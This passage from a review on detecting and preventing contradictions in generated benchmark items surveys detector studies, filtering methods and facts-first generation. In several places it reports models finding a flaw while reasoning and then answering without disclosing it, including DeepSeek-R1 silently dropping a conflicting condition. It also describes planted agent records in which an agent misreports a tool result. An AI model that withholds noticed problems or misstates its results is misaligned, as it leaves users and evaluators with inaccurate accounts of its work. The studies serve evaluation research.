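The same study found that results depended heavily on the prompt. Across all types of contradiction, telling Claude 3 Sonnet to think step by step raised its recall from 30% to 57%, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The same instruction cut Llama 3.3 70B's recall from 54% to 20%, so a prompt that works for one detector may not work for another.

Models also missed conflicts within one document more often than conflicts between two. Llama 3.3 70B caught 89% of the conflicts between documents but only 33% of those within one. Some of the conflicts were blatant. One biography states that a basketball player entered a league's all-time top five scorers on a certain date and then, in the next sentence, that he did not. The prompt asked whether "the documents" contained conflicting information, and the models may have interpreted this as a question about differences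 between documents. If so, a clearer question might have raised the detection rate within documents considerably.

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, tested models on contradictions that can't be found by comparing the statements two at a time. They described a chain of imaginary places by giving the distance east and north from each place to the next. For n places, n − 1 such statements fix every position, so any further statement must agree with the sum of the others. The researchers gave the models n statements that did not agree and asked where one place was relative to another. The models could instead answer "inconsistent".

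The table sets these results beside the same models' errors about east and west when the chain was consistent.

| Model | Errors on consistent chains | Contradictory chains recognised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27% | 58% |
| o1-mini | 6% | 91% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 99% |

The models that could add up the chain mostly noticed when it didn't close, and the others mostly didn't. GPT-4o's 15% is therefore probably due more to weak arithmetic over many steps than to a general inability to notice contradictions.

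The 99% also needs some caution, because Lin and colleagues report no test in which a model could wrongly call a consistent chain "inconsistent". A model that always answered "inconsistent" would have scored 100%. The 380 questions may all concern a single map, since 380 is the number of ordered pairs among twenty places.

### Newer detectors

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may score higher. More recent studies use different texts, so none of them shows directly how much detectors have improved.

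*When Stories Evolve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied contradictions that models introduced by accident while continuing interactive stories. Three models served as judges. To report a contradiction, a judge had to name a fact the story had already established, quote a later claim about the same person or thing and the same time, explain why both could not be true, and confirm that no event in between reconciled them. Missing information and implausible behaviour didn't count.

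The majority verdict matched human labels for 85.7% of a sample of 120 stories. Balanced accuracy, which weights contradictory and consistent stories equally, was 82.0%, compared with 76% for the best detector on Flawed Fictions, which had equal numbers of each. The strict definition may explain some of the difference, since it rules out many of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's false alarms. The human labels are also imperfect. If the annotators missed details as often as the English students did, a judge that missed the same details would still be scored as correct.

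*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on passages with planted errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly judged about 84% of the passages based on encyclopaedia articles and factual questions, while most of the other models scored between 50% and 70%. The errors in these passages are mainly falsehoods, such as a wrong date, rather than contradictions, so a reader needs outside knowledge to recognise them.

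Their other test is closer to the problem of contradictory items. It uses records of AI agents at work, with the user's instructions, the agent's tool calls and the results. In some of the planted errors, the agent misreports a result that appears earlier in the same record. The best scores were 72% in English and 65% in Chinese, with half a point for answering "uncertain". The set also includes invented premises and badly formed tool calls, so the rate for contradictions alone could be higher or lower. Even so, leading models of 2026 missed many errors they could have found by comparing one part of a text with another.

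Together with the map experiment, this suggests large gains in finding contradictions that require calculation, and smaller gains in finding those that require keeping track of events in a long text. Benchmark builders may now be able to check an item's arithmetic fairly easily with a good reasoning model, but checking the consistency of a long scenario still isn't easy.

### Answering without a warning

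A model taking a test is not told to look for errors. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, measured the effect of such an instruction with the PCBench benchmark. In one example, a library has 50 books, of which half are in English, 10% are in German and the rest are in Spanish, but a later sentence gives the German share as 20%. The test-taker must work out how many books are in Spanish, and the answer is 20 or 15, depending on which percentage is used.

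The benchmark has 1,200 problems based on school, college-entrance and competition mathematics. Each comes in three versions: the sound original, a flawed version, and the flawed version with an instruction to check the premises for errors. In half of the problems, the flaw is a contradiction. For some of these, GPT-4.1 added a condition that clashes with an existing one, as in the library example. For others, it worked out a consequence of several conditions, altered it, and added the altered statement to the problem. In the other half of the problems, the flaw is a mistake in a worked solution.

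The table shows how often some of the 15 models pointed out the flaw, averaged over all the problems.

| Model | No warning | Told to check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |

The gap is largest for o4-mini, which found most of the flaws when asked but mentioned only one in 25 otherwise. This is the same model that recognised 99% of the impossible maps. The study doesn't measure how often models criticise sound problems because they were told to check, so the right-hand column may overstate how well they detect flaws.

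Models detected direct contradictions more often than the other faults, but even the best detection rate without a warning was not much above 55%. Rates were lower when the added statement conflicted with a consequence of the other conditions, and they also fell as the mathematics got harder. DeepSeek-V3 mentioned about 48% of the flaws in school problems and 29% of those in the hardest problems.

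Some models notice a conflict but don't mention it in their answer. In another PCBench problem, a skein of yarn is 364 yards long, Mariah uses a quarter of a skein, and her grandmother uses half. An added sentence has Mariah using 182 yards, although a quarter of 364 is 91. DeepSeek-R1 went over this conflict repeatedly in its reasoning, considered whether the problem contained a misprint, and finally decided to ignore the fraction. It answered 364 yards without mentioning the conflict. If a builder had kept the original answer key of 273 yards, the grader would have recorded an ordinary arithmetic mistake.

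Contradictory items are hard to find from models' answers alone, because an answer usually looks as if the model misread the question or, if it happens to match the key, understood it. The reasoning is more informative, where builders can see it, and its length may also be a clue. On the easier problems, o3-mini wrote 3.9 times as much for the flawed version as for the original, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote 2.7 times as much. An item that produces unusually long reasoning may be worth a second look, although a difficult item with no flaw would also produce long reasoning.

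Many of the same researchers later tested newer models on questions with images. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,146 flawed inputs and gave them to 14 models without warning. A flaw counted as detected only if the response explicitly pointed it out, so a model that silently corrected the question got no credit. The average detection rate was 33.2%. GPT-5.1 reached 31.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 40.2%, and the three Qwen3-VL models scored between 53% and 60%.

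Only three of the benchmark's 12 types of flaw are contradictions, which can lie within the text, between two images, or between text and image. The other types include blurred images, missing images and unclear requests, so these rates aren't comparable with those from PCBench. But they do show that models released in late 2025 still tended to answer flawed questions without comment. In this study too, reasoning models often identified a flaw while reasoning but didn't mention it in the response.

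When GPT-5.1 objected to an input, its diagnosis was usually right, averaging 1.79 out of 2 for accuracy. How often models objected explained most of the differences in their overall scores. Models of different sizes from the same developer behaved much more alike than models from different developers, which suggests that training, more than ability, determines whether a model objects. A developer could probably change this behaviour, which would change a model's chance of matching the key on contradictory items without changing how well it reasons.

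### Whether planted errors resemble accidental ones

Experimenters plant errors because accidental ones are scarce. Qiu and colleagues point out that accidental errors are infrequent and unpredictable, differ between models, and are expensive to label. But recall on planted errors is useful to a benchmark builder only if accidental errors are about as easy to find.

One reason for doubt is that planted errors can read oddly. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers from AI conferences to test systems that write peer reviews. A model first mapped each paper's claims and evidence so that the researchers could choose statements at different distances from the main claims. They then replaced each chosen statement with one that contradicted the paper. People who read 50 of the replacements judged that 34% did not fit coherently with the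 neighbouring sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously machine-written.

A detector might flag such a passage merely because it is clumsy. To test for this, an experimenter would have to insert equally clumsy sentences that are consistent with the text and see whether the detector flags those too. Wan and Chen's consistent insertions in stories, described earlier, served this purpose, and their judge flagged a quarter of them.

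Teo and colleagues also tested the review systems on real mistakes, taken from papers that their authors had withdrawn. Their own system, which reads a paper three times before writing a review, identified 26% of these mistakes by a lenient standard and 16% by a strict one. The other systems identified at most 18% and 9%. When it could write four reviews of each paper, Teo and colleagues' system had found more than 70% of the planted contradictions in main claims. It found fewer of those in minor details.

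This evidence is weaker than it looks. The withdrawn papers were mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the planted errors were in AI papers. A faulty proof isn't necessarily a contradiction, and finding the fault may take a specialist. Some withdrawal notes were also vague. One mentioned only a flaw in Lemma 9, and a review that questioned the reasoning in Lemma 9 didn't count as finding the flaw under the strict standard. The drop is too large to dismiss, but the subject and the kind of mistake could explain it as easily as the planting could.

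The form of the conflict probably matters more for test items. Many planted contradictions are plain denials, like the sentence about the basketball player. Accidental contradictions more often arise when a rewrite changes one fact and leaves its consequences unchanged, as with Ana's joining date. On PCBench, Li and colleagues found that models were worse at noticing statements that conflicted with a consequence of other conditions than direct clashes. If the same is true of detectors, a filter's recall on plain denials will overstate the share of accidental contradictions it would catch.

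The way planted errors are selected also makes them easier to notice than accidental ones. A model and a majority of human readers had agreed that every error in Flawed Fictions was real when shown the explanation or the altered lines. Accidental contradictions have passed no such test, and some may be so obscure that nobody would accept them without a long argument. Experimenters also tend to choose facts that matter to the text, while accidental errors may more often involve minor details. In *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, most models were better at finding conflicts that involved a document's most important statement than those that involved its least important one.

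Chen and colleagues report agreement of 82% to 86% on stories with accidental contradictions. Detection was no worse than on the planted errors in Flawed Fictions, which is some evidence that accidental contradictions are no harder to notice than planted ones. But the judges had to match only the contradictions that human annotators had found, so we can't tell from this result how many both missed.

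Benchmark builders are well placed to settle the question because they have the seed items. A person who compares a rewritten item with its seed can list every fact that changed and check each statement that depends on it. This takes time, but it finds accidental contradictions without relying on a reader to notice them by chance. A builder who did this for a few hundred items could then run the same detector on the accidental contradictions and on planted ones in similar texts, and compare the recall rates.

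## Reports from benchmark builders: checks applied after the text is written

Most builders don't have time to compare every rewritten item with its seed, so they usually run automatic checks on the finished text. Some then have people read a sample of the items that pass. The checks range from asking a model whether an item looks sound to using a solver to prove that its statements can all be true together. Stricter checks catch more contradictions, but they need more information about the item, and some work only for certain kinds of question.

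### A model judge with a checklist

The simplest check is a prompt that lists possible faults and asks a model whether the item has any of them. *CoDiQ* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used one to build a collection of difficult mathematics and programming questions, intended mainly for training models. A model takes an easy seed question and makes it harder, up to eight times. After each rewrite, Qwen3-32B judges whether the question is solvable. The prompt defines a solvable question as one that supplies all the necessary information, has a clear objective and a determinable answer, and contains no contradictory constraints. The judge returns a verdict, a confidence score and a short reason. If it rejects the question, the process stops and the builders keep only the earlier versions.

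The judge found 26,122 questions unsolvable. The researchers grouped its reasons, placing 8,142 (31%) under "constraints and logic conflicts" and 8,630 under missing definitions or information. The finished collection has 44,453 sequences of questions, averaging about four rounds each. If the rejections come from the same run, the judge rejected roughly 4% of the rewrites for a conflict. Questions were more likely to be unsolvable the more times a small model had made them harder.

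A question judged "unsolvable" may still have an answer. In one rejected example, the solver must count the subsequences of a list that meet six conditions. The sum must be odd and leave certain remainders when divided by 3, 5, 7 and 11, and the length must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 8. As the paper points out, these conditions are compatible. A program could count the subsequences by keeping track of 18,480 combinations of remainders, though that would be too slow for a programming contest.

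Three experts with PhDs reviewed a sample of accepted and rejected questions (200 according to the main text, 300 according to an appendix). They agreed with the judge on 82% of the accepted questions and 90% of the rejected ones. The sound questions that the judge had rejected were too hard for it, a problem the paper calls the "Verifier Paradox".

The 90% figure makes the judge look more effective than it was, because the judge accepted far more questions than it rejected, and 18% of the accepted ones were faulty. If the counts do come from one run, the judge accepted between 140,000 and 190,000 questions and caught only 40% to 50% of all faulty questions. This estimate covers all kinds of faults, since the experts also checked clarity and completeness.

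Peng, Xu and colleagues also used the judge's confidence as part of the reward when training their question-writing model. This is risky because a contradictory question earns as much reward as a sound one if the judge misses the contradiction. The share of contradictions among accepted questions could then rise even with the same judge.

A checklist judge can find the contradiction in the Ana passage, but only if it does the subtraction without being prompted to check the dates.

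### Comparing pairs of statements

An NLI filter discards any item in which an NLI model labels a pair of statements as a contradiction. This catches direct denials, such as the one in the basketball player's biography. But as explained earlier, it lets the Ana passage through and tends to flag almost every longer text.

Some builders suggest NLI as a future improvement but have not tried it. Ju and colleagues suggested it for their entity substitutions, and *VietMed-MCQ* (Huynh, Dao and colleagues, 2026) suggests it for a test of Vietnamese traditional medicine. Each question in that test comes with a quotation from the source as evidence, and the NLI model would check whether the quotation supports the answer.

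With only one comparison per item, an error rate of 1% per pair stays at 1% per item, so false alarms would be much less of a problem. However, the comparison wouldn't show whether the source contradicts itself. In Ana's case, the quotation would be the sentence that gives the interval, the answer would be "two years", and the NLI model would correctly classify the quotation as supporting the answer.

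### Solving the item again without the key

Huynh and colleagues relied mainly on blind re-solving. They split textbooks and clinical guidelines into passages of about 2,000 characters. For each passage, Llama-3.1-70B wrote a question with four options, a key, an explanation and the supporting quotation. Qwen2.5-32B then answered the question, given the passage but not the key. A program searched the passage for the exact words of the quotation. The researchers kept a question only if Qwen's answer matched the key and the program found the quotation.

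Together, the two checks removed 269 of 3,459 questions, or 7.8%. A medical expert and four students then reviewed 500 of the 3,190 that remained. They accepted 94.2% without changes, asked for small revisions to 4.1%, and flagged 1.7% for possibly serious problems. Most faults concerned wording, such as ambiguous wrong options or outdated terms. The reviewers rated factual correctness, the quality of the wrong options, clinical relevance and language. None of these covers consistency, so the reviewers would probably have noticed a contradiction only if it also made the key look wrong or the question unclear.

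The search for the quotation shows only that the model didn't invent it. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that the search doesn't show whether the quotation supports the answer or is enough to establish it. In one of their examples, the question asks how to mix powdered food for a baby who is starting on solids, and the key is "moderately thin". The quotation says only that the mixture shouldn't be too thick. That rules out just one of the four options, though a reader can guess the answer from how they are worded.

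Some of the agreement between the models may also be due to chance. Option B was the key for 50.3% of the questions and option D for only 7.2%. If the second model guessed with the same preferences, it would match the key 35% of the time, compared with 25% if the keys were evenly spread. The researchers shuffled the options when they later tested models on the questions. Also shuffling them before the second model answered the questions would be an easy improvement.

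Blind re-solving keeps the Ana item if the second model copies the interval and removes it if the model subtracts the dates. A contradictory item therefore survives with a probability equal to the second model's g. The check removes some contradictory items but raises the average g of those that remain, at least for models similar to the second model. Those models are more likely to gain points than lose them on the surviving items.

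Asking the second model several times helps if its answers vary. If it answers "two years" with probability 2/3 on each independent attempt, it has a 98% chance of giving a different answer at least once in ten attempts. If it always copies the sentence, more attempts make no difference. Telling the model that it can answer "the passage contradicts itself" would probably work better, since models point out conflicts much more often when asked to check.

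### Running the answer as a program

For programming questions, a computer can do part of the checking. In *InfoSynth*, Garg, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write new Python problems based on two existing collections, MBPP (basic exercises) and LeetCode (harder ones). GPT-4o also wrote a solution and a set of tests for each problem, and a program ran the solution on the tests. If anything failed, GPT-4o received the results of all its attempts so far and revised the solution and the tests. The researchers left out problems that still failed after a fixed number of attempts.

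They made six sets this way. For the "Hard" sets, the researchers told the model to write only harder variations of existing problems. For the "Guided" sets, they favoured the new problems least like the existing ones. The last column shows how many of 100 randomly chosen problems passed a manual check that their solutions and tests were correct and matched the problem statement.

| Set | Generated | Kept | Removed | Correct, of 100 |
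|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-New | 1,002 | 539 | 46% | 97 |
| MBPP-Guided | 992 | 570 | 43% | 98 |
| MBPP-Hard | 1,007 | 219 | 78% | 96 |
| MBPP-Hard-Guided | 994 | 468 | 53% | 96 |
| Leetcode-New | 997 | 163 | 84% | 98 |
| Leetcode-Guided | 991 | 177 | 82% | 97 |

The paper describes the numbers in the "Kept" column as problems removed, but this must be a mistake, because the paper also reports that one model solved 45.83% of the problems in MBPP-New. That is 247 out of 539, and no whole number out of the other 463 gives the same percentage.

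The removal rates are far higher than the 7.8% for the medical questions, but contradictions probably account for little of the difference. Garg and colleagues sort the generated problems by whether the solution passes its tests, fails at least one, crashes, or comes in a form the program can't read. A contradictory problem could end up in any of these groups. The removal rate was highest for the LeetCode sets and for one of the sets of deliberately hard problems, which suggests that GPT-4o often failed to solve its own problems. Filtering also made the sets less novel, which the researchers attribute to unusual problems being harder for the model to solve. If so, the filter removed many sound problems because they were hard or unfamiliar.

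Running the code reliably catches tests that contradict one another. If one test requires the function to return −1 for an empty list and another requires it to return nothing, no solution can pass both. But the loop ends when the solution and the tests agree, which doesn't guarantee that both are right. The model can also make them agree by changing a correct test to fit a wrong solution.

The program never reads the problem statement, so it can't find contradictions in it. One of the paper's example problems combines two old ones. The function must rotate a list by a given number of steps while ensuring that no three consecutive elements of the result add up to more than a given limit. But the list and the number of steps already determine the result. If the list is 5, 5, 5 and the limit is 10, every rotation breaks the rule. If the solution returned an empty list in such cases and the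 tests expected one, the problem would still pass.

After the tests, GPT-4o also rewrites the problem statements to explain what should happen with unusual inputs. No program checks the new wording, but the manual check of 600 problems found faults in only 18.

### Telling the judge where to look

A judge is more likely to find a contradiction if it knows where to look. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, used this when they built UnsolvableQA, a collection of solvable and unsolvable problems. They wanted the contradictions, so they checked that each one was real.

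The researchers started with competition math problems that the model DeepSeek-Reasoner could solve. The model planned a contradiction for each problem, either by adding a conflicting condition or by changing a step of the solution so that it broke a mathematical axiom. A model then wrote a new problem containing the contradiction. DeepSeek-R1 read the new problem without help, and if it didn't find the contradiction, it read the problem again with the plan. The researchers kept only the problems that it judged unsolvable and checked the final test set by hand. They don't report how many problems failed.

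One of their problems shows why a hint can be necessary. It defines N as the largest four-digit number that becomes a multiple of 7 whenever any one of its digits is changed to 1. It then asks for Q + R, where Q and R are the quotient and remainder when N is divided by 1,000. N is 5,694, so the correct answer is 5 + 694 = 699. The contradictory version adds that N and Q + R leave the same remainder when divided by 7, but 5,694 leaves 3 and 699 leaves 6. Nobody can see this conflict without first finding N, so a judge with only a checklist would have to solve the whole problem.

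Leading models missed most contradictions of this kind, although they could answer "unsolvable". Gemini 3.0 Pro solved 95% of the sound competition problems in the test set but recognized only 21% of the contradictory ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 recognized 40%.

With a hint, though, the judge may accept a contradiction that isn't there, as the model that checked the Flawed Fictions stories often did. Each such mistake puts a sound problem in the wrong group for researchers who want contradictory problems, but a builder who wants to remove contradictions only loses a sound item, which may be easy to replace.

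An ordinary benchmark item has no plan of its contradictions, but the builder knows what the rewrite changed. In the Ana case, a program could compare the passage with its seed and give the judge the change in joining date, from March 2021 to March 2022. The judge would then have to identify the other statements that depend on that date, including the interval and the promotion date, and check whether they still hold. This would take only one or two extra model calls.

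### Translating the item into logic

UnsolvableQA also contains puzzles, such as mazes, for which the researchers didn't need a model judge. To make an unsolvable maze, they blocked a point on the route and had a program search everything still reachable from the start. If the search didn't reach the exit, the maze had no solution. A solver can check a written passage for consistency just as conclusively, but someone must first translate the passage into constraints.

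*SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested such translations by starting from the logic. Each of its 2,100 puzzles begins as a random formula, and a solver determines whether the formula's clauses can all be true at once. GPT-4o invents a story, gives each variable a meaning, and turns each clause into a sentence. The test-taker must say whether all the conditions can hold, so in this benchmark a contradiction can be the correct answer.

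GPT-4o then compares the sentences with the formula and looks for missing or additional conditions. In a second check, a model translates the sentences back into a formula, and the solver tests whether this new formula can be satisfied. The researchers drop the puzzle if the result differs from the original one. They don't report how many puzzles they dropped.

One of the formulas in the paper gives these conditions for three musicians:

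- Carol performs rock.
- Either Carol does not perform rock, or Bob performs jazz.
- Either Bob does not perform jazz, or Alice performs jazz.
- Alice does not perform jazz.

Carol performs rock, so Bob must perform jazz. Alice must then perform jazz too, but the last condition rules that out. Any three of the four conditions can hold together, so a filter that checked every pair and every group of three would find no conflict. A solver finds the conflict at once and can report the set of conditions involved, which logicians call an unsatisfiable core.

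The Ana passage works in the same way, but with numbers. Let J be the month in which she joined and P the month of her promotion, both counted from March 2021. The passage then says

J = 12

P = J + 24

P = 24

The first two lines give P = 36, and the third gives P = 24. A solver that handles whole numbers finds no valid assignment and identifies all three statements as the smallest conflicting set. The builder can use this set to locate the repair.

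A solver can also check the answer key. Let T be the constraints from the text, including any that the question adds, and let K be the statement that the keyed answer is correct. The builder tests whether T can be satisfied by itself, with K true, and with K false.

| Item | T alone | T with K true | T with K false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wrong key | Yes | No | Yes |
| Missing information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
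| Contradictory text | No | No | No |

A builder who tests only whether K can be false gets the same result for a sound item and a contradictory one, because the solver can prove any answer from a contradictory item, including the key. Also testing T by itself prevents this mistake.

### Where the translation can go wrong

The solver checks the constraints, which may not mean the same thing as the text. When people checked 100 examples from SATBench, the stories and the meanings of the variables were always right, but the translation of clauses into sentences was 97% accurate. In one case, the clause meant that if Dr. Brown had one project, he also had another, but the sentence said that he had the second if he did not have the first. This puzzle was in the finished dataset, so the error had passed both checks.

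The solver-based check can miss an error like this because it compares only the verdicts, and two different formulas can have the same verdict. The comparison is especially weak when the text is supposed to be consistent, because leaving out a condition can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. If the model skips a sentence, the verdict stays the same. Most benchmark builders want consistent items, and they usually don't have an original formula to compare with.

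A model translating the Ana passage might leave out the interval because it seems to follow from the dates, and the solver would then find no contradiction. A translation can also be too strict. If a passage describes a wait as "about two years" and the dates are 22 months apart, a constraint of exactly 24 months produces a false alarm.

Contradictions that depend on background knowledge are harder still to catch. If a woman speaks at a meeting an hour after it ended, a solver won't flag a contradiction unless somebody has added the rule that nobody can speak at a meeting that is over. Wei and colleagues avoid this problem by telling the test-taker that the story adds no rules to the listed conditions. A benchmark about ordinary passages can't do that, because readers need background knowledge to understand them.

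Solvers are therefore most useful for dates, durations, totals and rankings, where the constraints are short and most of the background knowledge needed is arithmetic. Builders can reduce translation errors by having two models translate the text separately and comparing the results statement by statement. A simple program could also check that every sentence containing a number or date has produced at least one constraint. In the Ana example, this check would reveal the missing interval.

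### Repairing or discarding an item

Once a check has identified the conflicting statements, the builder must decide whether to repair the item. The Ana passage has three simple repairs. Restoring the joining date of March 2021 brings back the seed item, which defeats the purpose of the rewrite. Changing the interval to one year makes the passage consistent, but the key must then change too. Moving the promotion to March 2024 keeps the new joining date and the old key, so it is probably the best choice.

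Even this repair could introduce another contradiction. If a later sentence says that Ana left the company at the end of 2023, her promotion would now come after her departure. The builder has to run all the checks again after a repair, including the one on the answer key.

Repair makes most sense when only a few statements conflict, the seed shows which fact changed, and the builder can work out the answer again. It is also worth the effort for hard items and those with many connected facts. Errors are more likely when such items are rewritten, so discarding every faulty one may make the test easier. Discarding an item is usually better if several conflicts overlap, if the question asks about an event that the passage rules out, or if careful readers can't agree on whether there is a contradiction.

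Discarding items also takes time. Garg and colleagues report spending 13 person-hours on MBPP-New, or about a minute and a half for each problem they kept. Leetcode-New, where they removed 84% of the problems, took 25 hours, or about nine minutes for each one kept. That is less than the 24 minutes Islam and colleagues' experts needed to inspect a question.

Garg and colleagues left failed problems out of the final sets but used them as seeds for the next round. This added variety, but a new problem may inherit a contradiction from its seed. Peng, Xu and colleagues avoid this by going back to the last version that passed.

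### Reading a sample of what passed

The last check is for people to read some of the items that the automatic checks approved. Yuan and colleagues did this for groups of related forecasting questions in their work on reconciling forecasts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote three kinds of group: a question and its negation, a series of events in which each implies the next (such as winning an election by at least 5% and by at least 1%), and a list of outcomes of which exactly one must happen. If the questions in a group aren't related as intended, the researchers will penalize forecasts that are compatible.

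A model judge checked every group, and the researchers then read 50 approved groups of each kind.

| Kind of group | Written | Approved | Rejected | Wrong, of 50 approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 1,581 | 1,580 | 0.1% | 0 |
| Ladder | 1,587 | 1,562 | 1.6% | 0 |
| List of outcomes | 404 | 369 | 8.7% | 0 |

The judge rejected more groups when more things had to fit together. A negation involves only two questions, but in a list of outcomes every pair must be incompatible and the list must cover every possibility. Contradictions are probably also more common in test items that have more connected facts.

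By the earlier formula for clean samples, up to 5.8% of the approved groups of each kind could still be wrong. The paper presents this figure as a limit on the judge's "false-pass rate", which would normally mean the share of bad groups that the judge approves. The audit can't establish that share, because finding no errors in 50 groups is compatible with very different values of it. If 5.8% of the approved negations were wrong, 92 bad ones would have passed, and the judge would have caught at most one bad negation out of 93. It is also possible that only one negation was bad and the judge caught it.

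We can use the audit to estimate how many of the wrong outcome lists the judge caught. If all 35 lists it rejected were wrong, it caught at least 62%, even assuming that 5.8% of the approved lists were wrong too. But the researchers report no review of the rejected lists, so some of the 35 may have been correct.

To find out what a judge misses, a builder can plant faulty groups, for example by swapping two steps of a ladder, and count how many the judge approves. The builder can also read a sample of the rejected items, as Peng, Xu and colleagues did, to estimate how many good items the filter throws away.

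## Reports from benchmark builders: fixing the facts before the text is written

Checking finished text is hard partly because the checker has to work out the facts from the prose. In facts-first generation, the builder first sets the facts in a database, a formula or a simulation, then produces both the text and the answer key from them.

For the passage about Ana, the record would store her joining date and the interval, and a program would calculate the promotion date. If the builder changes the joining date to March 2022, the promotion moves to March 2024 and the key is still two years. The record can't contradict itself about these three facts, because it stores only two of them. But a language model that turns the record into a passage can still write the wrong year, so the risk of a contradiction depends largely on how many decisions the builder leaves to the model.

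SATBench's puzzles start from a logical formula, and the program behind *LogiConBench* determines which propositions can be true together before translating them into ordinary language. The resulting texts are little more than lists of statements. Stories and company records also need people, places and events, and benchmark builders differ in how many of these details they let a model invent.

### A tree of facts and a story in chapters

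*MuSR* (Sprague, Ye and colleagues, 2023), an early system, left most of the details to the model. It has 756 reasoning puzzles, including 250 murder mysteries. Before each mystery is written, a program picks one of two suspects as the murderer and gives that suspect a means, a motive and an opportunity. The innocent suspect gets only two of these, plus a suspicious fact that has no bearing on the crime.

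GPT-4 then expands each fact into a tree of reasons. For example, a suspect might have had the opportunity because he had a key to the victim's study, and GPT-4 can then explain how he got the key. Each step produces two facts for the story and one piece of common sense that the story leaves unstated. A program rejects steps that give too much away, for instance by using the word "motive".

Finally, GPT-4 writes the story from the facts at the ends of the branches. When it received all of them at once, it tended to summarize and leave some out, so the researchers had it write a separate chapter about each suspect and then joined the chapters. They tested this on 25 stories of each kind, using GPT-4 to judge what share of the facts the text supported. For the murder mysteries, the share was 67% without chapters, 93% with them, and 95% when the program also screened the trees. Chapters didn't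 help with another kind of puzzle, about people who move objects while others may or may not be watching. The share there was 83% without chapters, 82% with them, and 87% with screening added.

If the story omits the clue to the murderer's opportunity, each suspect has two of the three marks of guilt and readers can't identify the murderer. Contradictions are more likely to come from details GPT-4 added, which these percentages don't measure. For example, two chapters could give different times for the same dinner even if every fact from the trees were present.

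Three people solved each sampled puzzle, and their majority answer matched the key for 94% of the murder mysteries, 95% of the object puzzles and all of the puzzles about assigning people to tasks. Faults that changed the answer were therefore probably uncommon, although each sample contained only 34 to 40 puzzles and four of the seven solvers had worked on the benchmark.

### A shared plan for half a million documents

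Roig (2026), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, writes that when a program fills in 100 personnel documents independently of one another, employees in the same department have different managers, and a person named as a manager in one document has a different position in another.

Checking every pair of documents for contradictions isn't practical in large collections. Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, generated about 512,000 emails, chat threads, tickets and other records of an invented company, which makes 131 billion pairs. They tried to prevent contradictions by giving the model a shared plan. People and a model together wrote a company overview, a list of major initiatives, a staff directory, a folder structure, and notes on what belongs in each folder. The model then divided the initiatives into projects of roughly 100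 documents.

When the model writes a project document, it has a list of all the documents planned for the project and can open those it has already written. For questions that require facts from several documents, it writes the documents in groups of 4 to 10, with the whole group in its context.

This works only if the model opens the right documents and uses them correctly. Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues describe no check that compares facts across a project's documents. When a model later wrote questions about a project, its instructions included looking for contradictions between documents, so the builders probably expected some.

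Supplying this much context for every document would have cost too much. For most of the collection, the model saw the overview, the initiatives, the folder notes and the file paths of other documents on the same topic, but not the staff directory. Many of these documents name colleagues who aren't in the directory. This contradicts the directory only if it is supposed to be complete, but it could easily spoil a question about who worked on something. So the builders took their questions about people, and their questions that combine several documents, from the more carefully written projects.

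The builders also treat the answer keys as provisional, because an unrelated document may add to the keyed answer or overrule it. Before release, they used three search systems to look for such documents and three model judges to assess the results. They discarded questions that needed a correction. This can catch a conflict between documents only if a search retrieves the conflicting one.

Some of the conflicts are deliberate. The model writes a near-copy of a document with certain facts changed, and the system records the pair. Twenty of the benchmark's 500 questions require the test-taker to work out which version is current. This is reasonable to test because real companies have plenty of outdated documents. The items are sound because their answer keys take the conflict into account. If the same conflict had been accidental, the key might have matched the wrong document.

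### A simulation that records what happened

Flynt's OrgForge gives the model much less freedom. A Python program simulates a company day by day, and language models write documents about the events the program has recorded. A 60-day simulation of a company that started with 41 employees produced 4,788 documents and 16,792 recorded events.

The centre of the system is the event log. Each entry gives the time and type of an event, the people and documents involved, and facts such as the cause of an outage. The program can add entries but can't change old ones. Questions and answer keys should come from the log, and the documents are only for the test-taker to search.

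Each morning, models acting as department planners read the log and the state of the company, and propose activities for the day. A fixed function, the validator, admits or rejects each proposal:

V: proposed event × current state × event log → {0, 1}

It runs five checks:

- Everyone involved must be on the staff list or a known outside contact.
- A new type of event must come with a known type of document.
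- Nobody may hold a celebration while the health of the company's computer systems is below 40 out of 100.
- Enough time must have passed since earlier events.
- An event to raise morale may take place only if morale is at or below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Only the check on people directly prevents a contradiction, and the others mainly keep the simulation plausible. Most of the consistency comes from facts that the program calculates itself. For instance, it keeps a separate clock cᵢ for each employee. When a group A takes part in a chain of events, such as a question and its reply, the program sets all their clocks to the latest one and then moves them forward by the time taken, Δ:

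cᵢ ← max{cⱼ : j ∈ A} + Δ, for every i in A

No reply can then carry an earlier time than the message it answers.

Invoices are calculated too. In one example, an outage lasts from day 8 to day 10. The contract allows one day to fix a fault, which leaves two days in breach. The customer pays $5,000 a month and gets 2% of that back for each day in breach, so the invoice shows a credit of $5,000 × 0.02 × 2 = $200. A model writing the invoice from memory could get the length of the outage, the rate or the multiplication wrong.

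### How the documents are tied to the log

Flynt describes three layers that connect the prose to the facts. The program puts the relevant facts into every prompt, so a model that writes an incident report receives the cause of the incident and the affected components. Decisions that change the company's state come from fixed fields in the model's output, never from its prose. The program writes the log entries itself, without reading the documents.

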